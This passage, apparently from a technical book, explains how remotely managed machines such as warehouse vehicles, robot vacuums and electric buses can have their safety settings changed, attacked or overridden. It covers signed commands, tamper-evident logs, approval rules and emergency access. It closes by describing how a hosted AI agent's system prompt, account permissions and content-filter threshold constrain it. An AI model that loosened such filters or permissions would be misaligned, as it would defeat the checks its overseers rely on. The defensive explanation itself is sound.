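A safety controller that is hard to tamper with can also be hard to repair, as Triton shows. According to the FBI, Schneider fixed the vulnerability in a version it released in June 2018, ten months after the August 2017 shutdown. In March 2022 the agency warned that older versions were still in use and vulnerable to a similar attack.

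A reasonable compromise is to deliver such updates remotely but install them locally. The vehicle downloads the new program into a separate memory, and the safety controller loads it only after someone turns the key in the vehicle. The maker still writes and tests the update, but an intruder in its network can't install one on forty vehicles overnight.

### The cost of site visits

Makers with large fleets can reduce the cost of on-site updates by having warehouse staff turn the key instead of sending technicians. Suppose 500 warehouses have 40 vehicles each. Sending a technician to each warehouse at 600 euros a visit would cost 300,000 euros per update. If warehouse staff do it in five minutes per vehicle, the whole fleet takes about 1,670 hours, or 50,000 euros at 30 euros an hour. That is 2.50 euros per vehicle, which seems a modest price for an update that the maker might need once or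 twice a year.

Turning the key proves only that someone was present. An intruder could plant a malicious update and wait for staff to install it during routine work. The vehicle should therefore also check the maker's signature and show the new limits on its own screen, so that a worker can see that the detection distance is about to drop from 3 metres to 1.

Local installation is harder to justify for an unmanned pumping station that takes a day to reach. Its operator might accept remote changes to the safety controller if a physical barrier backs it up. Jeffries and colleagues recommend such barriers for industrial plants, including pressure relief valves and dikes that contain a spill. They also point out that safety systems can lower the risk of cyberattack by using relays, which are simple electrical switches, instead of programmable controllers. A relay can't run malware, but it suits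 simple limits better than complicated ones because it can't, for example, calculate a stopping distance.

### The update service as a way back in

The most serious objection concerns the update service. If it can rewrite the safety controller without anyone at the vehicle, an intruder who gains access to the service can change v_hard remotely, even if the console refuses every unsafe value and the controller runs on separate hardware.

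A designer can easily overlook a path to the safety controller. In *TRITON*, a conference talk on the attack of that name, Carcano (2018) mentions data exchange, easier maintenance, convenience and lower cost in connection with links between safety systems and control networks. Each link may be sensible for those reasons, but it is also a possible route to the safety controller. Some routes are left over from the maker's own work. WaterISAC, which shares security warnings among water utilities, relayed a CISA advisory that listed "hidden functionality" and improper access control among the flaws in older Triconex products.

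For each hard limit, the designer should therefore look for the easiest way to change it from outside the vehicle, including through the factory's test commands and the maker's support tools. Digitally signing updates reduces the risk but does not remove it, because anyone with the signing key could still sign an update that changes the limit. The maker should keep that key on a computer with no network connection, not on the workstation that sends out the updates.

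Hardware can enforce a few limits that no update can change. The designer could choose a motor and gearing that cannot drive the vehicle faster than about 1.8 metres per second on a level floor, and wire a contact strip on the front bumper directly to the motor's power supply. These measures would soften a collision but not prevent one, because the strip acts only after the vehicle has touched somebody. Preventing a collision still requires the scanner and the program that reads it. The designer can protect that program from a remote intruder by allowing only somebody standing beside the vehicle to replace it.

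## Deciding and recording who may change a safety setting

Somebody has to stand beside the vehicle to replace its safety program, but a warehouse can't send a worker to all forty vehicles whenever it wants a different speed limit. Such settings must be changeable remotely, so the designer needs a procedure that allows authorised changes and blocks all others.

Suppose the warehouse company has cleared its aisles and asks the maker to raise the speed limit from 1.5 to 2 metres per second. The hard limit is 2, so the vehicle can accept the new value. At that speed it needs 4.17 metres to stop before reaching someone walking towards it, so the request also includes raising the detection distance from 3 to 4.5 metres. A technician at the maker's support desk prepares the change.

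Much of the official advice on requests to change a safety setting is in CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four US government departments and bureaus. Under zero trust, a system checks every request, even from users and devices on the right network, because an intruder may already be inside. The guide is for owners and operators, but many of its measures work only if the designer has built them into the product.

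### Who is asking

The technician logs in with an account that nobody else uses, and every vehicle has its own cryptographic key. Giving each person and device unique credentials limits what a thief can reach with one stolen credential, and it lets the warehouse find out later who made a change. It doesn't stop someone who has stolen the technician's password.

A second proof of identity, such as a small hardware key that the technician plugs in, stops most of those thieves. A code sent by text message is weaker because intruders can redirect it to their own phones, as they did at the Saudi plant. CISA wants a second factor for changes to the software or logic of critical systems, and for all privileged access from outside. Neither a key nor a code helps if malware on the technician's laptop sends its own requests after login.

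These checks don't help if another route into the system bypasses them. In May 2026 Universal Robots, which makes robot arms that work beside people, disclosed that a network service in its PolyScope 5 software accepted commands without a login. According to the company's *CVE-2026-8153* (2026), anyone who could reach the service over the network could run commands on the robot's operating system and compromise its controller. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The company did not state whether an attacker could also have reached the arm's safety functions.

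An attacker could use the flaw only if the service was switched on and reachable, and a company firewall would normally block access from the internet. Someone already on the factory network had a much easier route. Universal Robots fixed the flaw in version 5.25.1 and knew of no attacks that had used it. Customers who couldn't update could switch the service off or restrict it to trusted computers. Restricting it is a weak defence, because the intruders in the Triton attack controlled a computer with a permitted address.

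A designer should list every service that accepts commands, including old ones that few customers use, and leave each one off until a customer needs it.

### What the account may change

After the login, the console checks whether the technician's role covers this setting on these vehicles. Such roles follow the rule of least privilege, which gives each person, program and device only the permissions its job needs. The rule prevents a clerk who may check batteries, or an AI agent whose job is to clear stoppages, from changing speed limits. It doesn't prevent a technician with the right role from misusing it. CISA suggests treating any account that could compromise safety as privileged, whatever its title.

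Devices need limited roles too. The researcher tokay0 took a certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and could use it to command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud, because SharkNinja had never restricted each certificate to its own vacuum (Tom's Hardware, *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands*). A penetration tester quoted in Rogerson's *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (2026) called this "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

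tokay0 watched one region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816 (44%) sent a reply that he took as confirmation that the vacuum would run remote commands. The figure does not measure how many vacuums anyone took over, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

*Unpatched Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the vacuum tokay0 bought as a target had a properly restricted certificate, so nobody could have used it to command other machines. However, the vacuum still accepted commands from an older one. He inferred that SharkNinja had corrected the permissions on newer models but not on older ones.

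SharkNinja could probably have found the problem itself, because Amazon sells an auditing service that flags this kind of permission as critical. The repair needed only a change in SharkNinja's cloud account, with no new software on any vacuum. Even so, the flaw was still unfixed when tokay0 published on 13 July, having first written to the company on 1 March. He recorded it as patched on 20 July. Earlier in the year, Fortune (2026) had reported a similar failure at DJI, whose servers treated one man as the owner of nearly 7,000 robot vacuums in 24 countries.

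The certificate on the warehouse vehicle should let the vehicle report its own state and receive commands addressed to it, but not send any commands.

### Consent, a second approver and a time limit

The request then goes to the warehouse manager, who sees the technician's name, the reason, the vehicles affected, and the old and new values. Nothing changes until the manager agrees. This stops the maker from acting without the owner's knowledge, as Yarbo could with its mowers, but it doesn't protect the packers from a manager who wants faster deliveries and overlooks stopping distances.

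A safety engineer therefore has to approve the request as well. CISA recommends that several specialists review every change to an industrial system before management formally authorises it, with one of them specifically checking the effect on safety. The engineer's screen should show the 4.17 metres the vehicle needs beside the 4.5 metres requested, because an approver who sees only a button will probably approve the request without checking it.

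Requiring two people to approve a change to a safety setting stops a single dishonest insider or hijacked account, but not two people who collude or an intruder who controls a computer that both approvers use to log in.

Products often lack dual approval. WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, which compares that control software with the industrial security standard IEC 62443, marks dual approval as "Fail". CIP's *iec62443-4-2-FR-2*, the equivalent table for an open-source industrial platform, lists it as unsupported. An operator can still require two signatures on paper, but someone who reaches the control software directly can bypass that requirement.

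A designer can let a technician change safety settings only during a set period, such as 10:00 to 10:30. CISA calls this just-in-time access and notes that operators often use it to confine outside vendors to agreed maintenance windows. The time limit stops a stranger who finds the technician's laptop open that evening, or a contractor whose job ended last month, from changing the settings. Someone who takes over the session at 10:15 can still use it until 10:30.

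### The signed command

The console now writes the change as a message: vehicle 14, speed limit 2 metres per second, detection distance 4.5 metres, serial number 118, valid until 10:40 today. The technician and the safety engineer each sign it with their own hardware key. A digital signature is a number computed from the message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can use the signature to check that the private key's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

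The vehicle stores the two public keys and ignores any message that doesn't carry both signatures. An intruder who takes over the console can delay or block commands but can't write a valid one. The same rule would have protected the Shark vacuums, since no vacuum would have held a key that could sign commands for another. If malware on the technician's laptop shows one value and submits a different one, the engineer, working on a separate computer, has a chance to notice.

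A valid command can do harm if it is sent again later. Suppose an intruder records command 118, which sets a vehicle's speed limit to 2 metres per second. The next day a supervisor uses command 119 to lower the limit to 0.5 metres per second because of an oil spill. If the intruder then resends command 118, its signatures are still genuine, so without a further check the vehicle would speed up to 2 metres per second on the oil. The serial number prevents this replay because the vehicle stores the highest number it has accepted, 119, and refuses any command whose number is not higher.

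The expiry time protects against an intruder who blocks a command and delivers it later. For example, an intruder might block command 118 and deliver it after three weeks. If the vehicle has received no higher-numbered command, the serial number is still valid, but the vehicle refuses the command because it expired at 10:40. This works only if the vehicle's clock is right, so commands that set the clock need the same protection. The vehicle must also remember the last serial number through a restart or a factory reset, or an intruder could reset it and replay old commands from number 1.

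A signature proves who sent a message but doesn't hide its contents, and a speed limit hardly needs to be secret. CISA generally ranks signing above encryption for industrial controls, partly because an expired certificate need not halt operations if messages are unencrypted.

After checking the signatures, serial number and expiry time, the vehicle checks the values itself, whoever sent them. It would refuse 2 metres per second with the old 3-metre distance even if every manager had signed. A thief who had both keys could still get a safe combination accepted. The vehicle should also read the message as a fixed list of fields and reject anything else. The Universal Robots service passed its input to the operating system without filtering it properly. A login would have reduced the number of people who could exploit that flaw, but it would not have limited what they could do.

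### One vehicle first

Vehicle 14 runs at the new limit for ten days before the other thirty-nine vehicles change. The stopping distance calculations are correct, but the sideways force on a load in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so at 2 metres per second it is 78% higher than before. Suppose this makes a tall pallet tip once in 1,000 trips, and each vehicle makes 100 trips a day. A one-day trial would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while a ten-day trial would have about a 63% chance. If the warehouse changed all forty vehicles at once, about four pallets would tip each day.

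A trial mainly catches honest mistakes and authorised changes that turn out to be dangerous. It does little against an intruder who can skip it. Requiring each signed command to name a single vehicle helps somewhat, because nobody can reuse the command for vehicle 14 on vehicle 15.

If nobody has confirmed the new values after ten days, vehicle 14 automatically returns to 1.5 metres per second and, once it has slowed down, to the 3-metre distance. This reverses changes that people have forgotten or that an intruder made unnoticed, though an intruder with the right keys could also confirm the new values. CISA recommends making a full backup immediately before and after any configuration change, which preserves the values to return to.

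Returning a setting automatically to its old value is safe only when the old value is more cautious, so the reduced limit for the oil spill must not expire.

### Signed updates

Updates use the same method. The maker signs the new program, and the vehicle verifies the signature before it installs anything. This stops outsiders who take over the download server or alter the file in transit, but not bad software that the maker signed. In 2025, for example, Volvo released an update that could disable a car's brakes.

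Replay is a danger here too, because an old version with a known flaw still has a genuine signature. An intruder could install it and then use the flaw. The vehicle can refuse versions older than the one it runs, but then the warehouse can't go back if the new version is worse. A compromise is to store a minimum version number that the maker raises only when an older version has a serious flaw. The warehouse can then return to an earlier version, but not to one known to be dangerous.

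### A log that reveals tampering

When vehicle 14 accepts the command, it records who signed it, the old and new values, the reason, the serial number and the time. It also records refused commands, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. The designer can chain the entries together to guard against later deletion by somebody with administrative access.

The chain uses a hash function, a calculation that turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. MiR's checksums do a similar job for configuration files. Each entry in the log carries a hash computed from the entry and from the previous hash:

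h_n = H(h_(n−1), entry_n)

Here entry_n is the nth entry, h_n is its hash, and H is the hash function. The principle can be worked through by hand with a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds the recorded speed limit in centimetres per second, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 1. The log contains the limit at delivery, the increase, and a reduction after a pallet swayed in a bend.

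| Entry | Speed limit | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 37 × 1 + 150 = 187 | 187 |
| 2 | 200 | 37 × 187 + 200 = 7,119 | 119 |
| 3 | 170 | 37 × 119 + 170 = 4,573 | 573 |

Suppose somebody changes the second entry from 200 to 150 to hide the increase. An inspector who repeats the calculation gets 7,069, so the hash should be 069, but the log has 119. If the forger corrects that hash, the third one should become 723, but the log still has 573. To avoid detection, the forger has to rewrite every later hash.

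A forger with access to the whole log can easily recompute the hashes. The rewritten chain of 187, 069 and 723 is consistent, so an inspector can detect the forgery only by knowing from another source that the last hash used to be 573. The vehicle should therefore send its latest hash regularly to a computer that the forger doesn't control. If it does so every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour undetected. CISA similarly advises sending recordings of privileged sessions out of the plant's network through a channel that nobody can use to get back in. The maker and the warehouse company should each keep the hashes, since either may have something to hide after an accident.

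The toy function is too weak for real use because changing the second entry to 1,200 would also give 119, so the forgery would go undetected. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit output. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same SHA-256 hash.

Even a perfect chain can't show that an entry was true when the vehicle wrote it. If a thief used the technician's key, the log shows the technician's name. The chain also can't reveal an event that the vehicle never recorded, such as a change an intruder made through a service that doesn't write to the log. If somebody deletes the last few entries, the remaining chain is still valid, and only an outside copy or a gap in the serial numbers reveals the deletion. Nor does a log establish whether the change was safe or whether the approvers had the right to approve it. The EU's rules on machinery and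 AI govern how long a company must keep the record.

### What IEC 62443 requires

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards on the security of industrial control systems. Part 4-2 covers individual components, such as the warehouse vehicle's controllers and software. It groups the technical requirements under seven headings, including identifying users, controlling what they may do and protecting the integrity of the system (IEC, 2019). Each requirement applies from a certain security level upward, on a scale of 1 to 4.

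| Capability | Lowest level that requires it |
|---|---|
| Record changes to the configuration | 1 |
| Identify each human user individually | 2 |
| Give permissions by role | 2 |
| End remote sessions | 2 |
| Ask for more than one proof of identity | 3 |
| Protect keys with hardware | 3 |
| Require two approvals for critical actions | 4 |

Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (ISCI, 2024) points out that it doesn't address deliberate attacks, and ISCI, the body behind a certification scheme for such products, wants buyers to start from level 2. But a vehicle that meets level 2 can still let a technician change the speed limit with only a password and nobody else's approval. A buyer who wants the whole procedure has to ask for those capabilities by name, because level 2 certification doesn't guarantee them.

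The standard requires capabilities that the operator may not use. It also lets a component rely on a larger system, such as a central directory of accounts, for some of them. A certificate is therefore weak evidence of how a particular warehouse has set up its console.

CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment that went out for comment in February, would align part 4-2 with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products. It would change the requirements on authorisation, audit records and updates. It would also add a method for evaluating products, with acceptance criteria for each requirement, which may make certificates easier to compare.

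### Delay and lock-out

If two approvers each need 15 minutes to review the speed change, the request takes only half an hour of work for the whole fleet. Reviewing thirty small changes a day the same way would take 15 hours, so the full procedure should cover only the settings that rank highest for safety.

Delay can be dangerous. CISA acknowledges that formal reviews in industrial plants are almost always slower than ordinary software patching, and wants operators to agree in advance when a flaw that attackers are already using justifies moving faster. It also warns that staff will find unofficial workarounds if time-limited access doesn't arrive promptly. For example, an unofficial remote-control program on a warehouse laptop would bypass every step above.

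Lowering the speed limit should need less approval than raising it. Raising it to 2 metres per second can wait a day for the engineer, but lowering it because of an oil spill is urgent, so one supervisor should be able to do that alone. Anybody may press the stop button.

The same asymmetry limits the harm from lock-out. If the engineer loses the hardware key or a certificate expires, the vehicles keep running at 1.5 metres per second and the warehouse loses some speed. Lock-out is much worse where staff need access to prevent an accident. Many systems block an account after several wrong passwords, so an attacker can lock staff out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. IEC 62443 warns against automatic blocking at workstations where operators must be able to react to an emergency immediately. CISA calls emergency access "non-negotiable", but urgent exceptions need limits of their own.

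### Insiders and stolen keys

Somebody who can edit the roles can defeat the procedure while following every step. An administrator at the maker could create a second account, give it the engineer's role, and use it to approve their own request. The designer can prevent this by having the vehicle accept only signatures from keys that the warehouse has registered at the vehicle, so that a new entry in the maker's database has no effect by itself.

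Old equipment makes insiders harder to control. CISA accepts that operators in some plants share privileged accounts. It suggests storing those credentials in a digital vault, which makes them easier to change when an employee leaves. It also suggests routing remote sessions through a jump host, a hardened computer that checks users before they reach the older machines. Plant staff can then identify who entered the jump host, even if the machine behind it shows only the shared account.

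The signing keys are the most valuable thing to steal. Suppose the maker has sold 40 vehicles to each of 500 warehouses, and all 20,000 accept commands from one key. If that key has a 1% chance of being stolen each year, an average of 200 vehicles a year will be exposed. The average is the same if each warehouse has its own key with the same 1% chance of theft, because about five keys a year will be stolen, each exposing 40 vehicles. The maker may even guard one key better than 500 warehouses guard theirs.

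Separate keys are still better for settings, because one stolen key can then affect at most 40 vehicles, and a thief has less to gain from each attempt. Updates have to be the same everywhere, so a single key is hard to avoid. The maker can keep that key offline and also require a second signature from a key that other people hold elsewhere.

A single cloud account can also control permissions for a whole fleet. SharkNinja could correct the rules for every vacuum at once from its own account, which made the repair easy once the company acted. Anyone who took over that account could presumably have loosened the rules just as fast. Vehicles that verify signatures themselves don't depend on a cloud account in this way.

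The maker also needs a way to replace a stolen key. If the stolen key can authorise its replacement, the thief can install a new one first and lock the maker out. A separate key, used for nothing else and kept offline, should authorise replacements.

The signature method may also become insecure while the vehicle is still in use. On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for securing classified systems, advised owners and suppliers of national security systems to move to methods that quantum computers can't break. It warned that algorithms for signing firmware can be difficult to update over a device's life, and that buyers who neglect this at purchase could have to replace hardware later. The warning followed discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptographic systems now in use, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other bodies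 saw no immediate and widespread threat. A warehouse vehicle is a less attractive target than a military network, but its maker should still give it enough memory and processing power to verify a different kind of signature later.

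## Emergency and maintenance overrides

If vehicle 14's scanner fails while the vehicle is blocking a fire exit, the safety controller will not let it move. A design that prevented every override would leave it there during a fire. *Statement 11*, the part of the Australian government's AI standard that covers safety design, requires agencies to build in interventions, including a manual override.

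An override is legitimate only if the person making it has the right to do so, the safety function prevents a necessary action, another measure limits the danger in the meantime, and the override ends when the need does. The technician who mutes the scanner and drives vehicle 14 to the workshop at 0.3 metres per second meets these conditions. A manager who shortens the detection distance because the vehicles keep stopping may have the right to do so, but puts nothing in place of the lost distance and probably never restores it.

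People commonly have good reasons to run a machine with a guard or sensor disabled, to bypass permission checks in an emergency, or to stop a machine remotely. A stop command usually triggers a safety function, but some systems keep people safe by running, and stopping them is an override.

### Working with a guard disabled

Under the European Union's machinery regulation, people should be able to adjust and repair a machine while it stands still, but some work requires the machine to move. A mechanic finding out why the warehouse vehicle pulls to the left has to watch its wheels turn, perhaps from closer than the scanner allows. For such work, Annex III, section 1.2.5, requires a selector that can be locked in each operating mode. If a mode disables a protective device, the selector must meet four conditions at the same time.

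| Condition | On the warehouse vehicle | Can a remote user meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disable all other control and operating modes | The fleet software cannot send the vehicle on a trip | Yes, if the vehicle enforces it |
| Allow hazardous functions only through controls that need sustained action | The vehicle moves only while somebody holds a button | Only in form |
| Allow hazardous functions only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent hazards from linked sequences | The vehicle stays below 0.3 m/s, and its arrival at a conveyor does not start the conveyor | Partly, because linked machines differ from site to site |
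| Prevent anyone from setting off hazardous functions by acting on the sensors, deliberately or not | Touching the pallet sensor does not raise the forks | Yes, if the vehicle enforces it |

A button that must be held down to keep a vehicle moving protects people mainly because the person holding it is beside the vehicle. That person lets go on seeing a colleague step forward, or on being hit. If the vehicle is moving at 0.3 metres per second and takes its usual half second to react, it stops within 0.18 metres. A technician 500 kilometres away can also hold down the button, but if the video arrives a second late, the vehicle travels another 0.3 metres before the technician can see the colleague, who may also be outside the camera's view.

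The regulation also requires operators to be able to control the parts they are working on from where they are adjusting them. A remote technician cannot meet this requirement on behalf of a mechanic whose hands are under the forks. If the selector can't meet all four conditions at once, it must activate other measures that make the area safe to work in, such as a barrier across the aisle, and somebody on site would have to check that nobody is behind the barrier.

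The sensible arrangement is a key on the vehicle that selects the maintenance mode, with the mechanic holding the button while the remote technician reads the diagnostics and suggests the next move. The regulation would also allow another selection method that limits certain functions to certain categories of operator. A login might qualify, but someone could then use a stolen login to select the mode. The regulation also requires a way to isolate the machine from its energy sources, and it must be lockable if reconnection could be dangerous. With a padlock on the isolation switch, no remote command can start the vehicle while the mechanic is under it.

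### Surveys of defeated safeguards

If a machine has no usable maintenance mode, people improvise one. The best-known evidence comes from the German accident insurers, whose researchers collected 940 questionnaires, about 65% of them from inspectors and workplace safety specialists. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), respondents estimated that nearly 37% of protective devices on machines were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% permanently defeated and 23% temporarily defeated.

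When asked an open question about reasons, respondents named faster work in about 22% of cases, time or performance pressure in 14% and higher output in 7%, so 43% of the reasons were about time. Inspectors also recorded 202 cases in factories. Of the machines involved, 58% dated from 1995 or later and about half had a CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU rules. The insurers' press release, published by DGUV, described the "great majority" as recent and CE-marked, which the report's figures don't support, but the problem was clearly not confined to old machines. In some cases people couldn't carry out maintenance without defeating a safeguard, and some suppliers explained how to defeat it and provided the tools.

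The 37% figure is an average of opinions, mostly about metalworking firms, not a count of devices. Apfeld and colleagues also warned that the 202 cases may overrepresent easily visible tampering relative to tampering in software. This matters for remotely managed machines because an inspector can see that a guard is missing but not that a detection distance has been shortened in software.

The insurers ran another survey between 2020 and 2022, reported in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. The 839 respondents estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% temporarily. More than half believed that the problem had declined over ten years. The drop from 37% in the earlier survey to 27.2% only weakly supports this belief, because the newer survey covered many industries and asked about machines instead of individual devices. In wood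 and metal processing, the closest match to the earlier sample, the estimate was 39.6%.

Respondents most often linked defeating safeguards to troubleshooting (63.3%), setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), the kinds of work section 1.2.5 is meant for. About half knew of a case in which a superior was aware that a safeguard had been defeated. One in five (21.3%) had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard while commissioning or servicing a machine, so designers can hardly assume that only careless customers do this.

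People seem to defeat safeguards less often when the safeguards hinder work less. In the newer survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, compared with 14.9% for protective devices such as light barriers. Apfeld and colleagues had earlier found the same for laser scanners. This is encouraging for the warehouse vehicle, but nobody could mute those scanners from a console in ten seconds. If dust stops the vehicle thirty times a day, the designer will probably improve safety more by reducing the needless stops than by adding another approval step.

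### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals usually handle urgent exceptions to permission checks with "break-the-glass" access. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* describes this as a way for clinicians to override normal access controls in a true emergency, provided that they justify the override, the system logs it automatically and somebody reviews it later.

Australia's national health record system lets patients restrict who sees their records. According to OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, a healthcare provider may override the restriction if it reasonably believes that access is necessary to lessen a serious threat to somebody's life, health or safety, and that asking for the patient's consent is unreasonable or impracticable. Consent isn't needed if the threat is to public health, such as an infection spreading through a hospital. Working in an emergency department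 doesn't by itself justify an override, and neither does a patient forgetting their access code.

The provider must confirm on screen that the conditions are met. The whole organisation then has access for five days, after which the patient's restrictions return, and a longer emergency needs a new request. Some information stays closed even during emergency access, including documents the patient has hidden. The system notifies the agency that runs it, which may ask for an explanation, and patients can choose to receive a text message. The organisation should keep a register of the reasons for access and compare it with its access logs. Misuse can lead to civil or criminal penalties. New rules took effect in April 2026. Organisations must now keep records showing how they have applied their access policies, according to EMPHN's *My Health Record*, a page from a Melbourne health network.

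Review is the weak point of emergency access. The regulator OAIC found in *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system* that fewer than 13% of the organisations that answered its survey reviewed their access logs. Only 5% gave no authorised reason for using emergency access, but these reasons were self-reported.

Emergency access can also become routine. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, had authorised themselves to open roughly half of 100,000 patient records. At five minutes each, reviewing 50,000 records would take one person more than two years. Many of those staff were probably treating patients whose records their normal permissions did not cover, in which case the remedy is to correct the permissions.

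A warehouse could copy much of how a hospital handles emergency access to patient records. A supervisor who finds vehicle 14 across the fire exit could press an emergency button on the vehicle, give a reason and move it for up to ten minutes, while the vehicle alerts the safety engineer. But a hospital can rely on review afterwards because opening a record doesn't physically hurt the patient, whereas a moving vehicle could crush someone's foot. Emergency access to a machine should therefore let somebody skip the second approver, but not the hard limits. The vehicle would still move at no more than 0.3 metres per second, and only while the supervisor held the button.

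### When stopping is dangerous

The warehouse vehicle is nearly always safe once it stops, except when it blocks an exit.

A bus in a road tunnel should usually drive out before it stops, unless its brakes or steering have failed. If it halts inside, other traffic may run into it from behind, and if its battery is on fire, the passengers have to get out into smoke. A driver can decide to keep going, but not if a remote command has cut the power.

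When a patient cannot breathe alone, the ventilator's pumping is the safety function, because a few minutes without it can kill. The ventilator's safe state is therefore to keep pumping at the last settings and sound an alarm until a nurse takes over. No remote user should be able to stop the ventilator, and even the bedside switch needs a cover to prevent accidental presses.

A robot arm holding a heavy casting over a workbench may need power to keep its grip. The EU's machinery regulation requires that a held piece not fall, even when the power fails, so a designer might use a gripper that springs keep closed. Where a stop has to leave the power on, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop. Standing still can also be the wrong response if the arm has pinned somebody against the bench, so the regulation requires the emergency stop to trigger protective movements where necessary,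 such as backing away. It doesn't require an emergency stop on a machine where one would not lessen the risk. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight likewise calls for a stop button, or something similar, that brings a system to a halt in a safe state.

### The Norwegian bus tests

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, examined whether a bus maker could stop its buses remotely. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, engineers took a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL into a mountain, where they were isolated from outside signals. The team looked at whether the cameras could be used for spying and whether the makers' digital access could be used to affect the buses.

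The cameras had no internet connection. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air, but the Yutong bus could. The Yutong bus's mobile connection, through a Romanian SIM card, reached the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The test identified a possible route for doing this, but Ruter did not report having stopped the bus that way. Ruter explained in Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) that nobody could drive the bus remotely. Experts also found flaws in an update platform that Yutong and other companies used, and its provider has since fixed them.

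Yutong rejected the conclusion and said that software could not manipulate steering, braking or acceleration (electrive, *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, 2025). It also said that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and only for comfort, interface and diagnostic functions (Sustainable Bus, *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*).

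Much of this reply doesn't answer Ruter, which never claimed that Yutong could steer a bus. The disagreement is over the power supply, since a bus without power stops regardless of its brakes. An approval rule doesn't settle that, because it restricts Yutong but not someone who breaks into its update service. A British inquiry that ended in January 2026 agreed with Ruter that remote disabling was technically possible, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school. There is no evidence that Yutong ever tried to disable a bus remotely.

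In September 2026 an audit by the accountancy firm EY for the Danish transport company Movia gave Yutong top marks on several benchmarks, including software update management. Yutong cited this result in The Straits Times' *China’s bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over*. Good management makes misuse of remote access less likely, but it doesn't remove that access.

In *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* (Thubron), Movia's chief operating officer said that any electric bus with online software can in principle be deactivated remotely. In August 2026 Norway proposed limiting public bus purchases from countries with which it has no formal security pact, including China. The limits would exclude some makers, but a European bus with the same kind of update connection could have the same weakness.

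The Yutong bus had only one route from outside to its critical functions, so the bus is easy to isolate. Ruter is building firewalls that keep control local and is delaying incoming signals so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. The delay also holds back urgent fixes, so Ruter will need a quick way to release them.

A remote stop can be less abrupt than a power cut. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* reports that General Motors' OnStar service can slow a stolen car to idle speed while its brakes and steering keep working, or prevent it from restarting once it is parked. If a remote command could only prevent a bus from restarting at the depot, it would not strand passengers in a tunnel.

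### Who may stop, restart or loosen

For machines that are safe when they stand still, a reasonable rule is that anyone beside the machine can stop it, fewer people can stop it remotely, and restarting it or loosening its limits remotely is hardest. Someone beside the machine can see the danger, and pressing stop by mistake halts only that machine. A remote command can halt a whole fleet, and anyone on the Vision 60 robot's Wi-Fi could send one. A mistaken restart is worse, because someone may be under the machine. The EU's machinery regulation similarly requires that, where a machine has several control positions, using one blocks the others, except for the stop controls.

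The restriction on remote stops is the most debatable part. One supervisor should be able to stop all forty warehouse vehicles without waiting for a second approver, because a bad update could make them fail to avoid people, and an unwanted stop mostly costs money. An unwanted stop of a hundred buses could strand passengers in tunnels and delay people on their way to hospital. For buses, the transport operator's control room should hold the permission instead of the maker, and the command should tell each driver to pull in at the next safe place.

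Making restarts hard also has a drawback, because a vehicle may stop for a scrap of packaging at three in the morning, when nobody is there to help. The regulation allows an automatic machine to restart by itself after a stoppage if that creates no hazard, so the vehicle can drive on once its scanner detects a clear floor. Only an emergency stop or an unexplained fault requires someone to check the vehicle in person.

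A rule that lets one person stop a system remotely but requires two to restart it does not work for systems that protect people by running, such as ventilators. For a pump that keeps a road underpass from flooding, the designer should reverse the rule, so that one engineer can restart the pump from home but stopping it remotely takes two.

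## Safety settings of hosted AI models and agents

The warehouse company also rents an AI assistant that runs on a large language model in someone else's data centre. Supervisors type requests such as "clear aisle 6", and the assistant carries them out by sending commands to the fleet software. Software that uses tools to complete a task is called an agent. The assistant has no brakes or scanner of its own, so its safety depends mostly on settings and text that someone can edit over the internet.

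### What an administrator can reach

The system prompt is a standing text that the model receives with every request. The warehouse's prompt might tell the assistant to help supervisors move vehicles and never to raise a speed limit. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), a European standard on the security of AI systems, defines a system prompt as instructions that guide a model's behaviour, and guardrails as constraints that "control and limit" what the system does. The difference matters because a model usually, but not always, follows its prompt. If the assistant's account has no permission to raise speed limits, it can't raise them even if the model doesn't follow its prompt.

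A content filter is a separate program that scores the text going into and out of the model and blocks anything above a threshold. If it rates how dangerous a text is from 0 to 1, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lets through everything rated between the two, even though the higher number sounds stricter.

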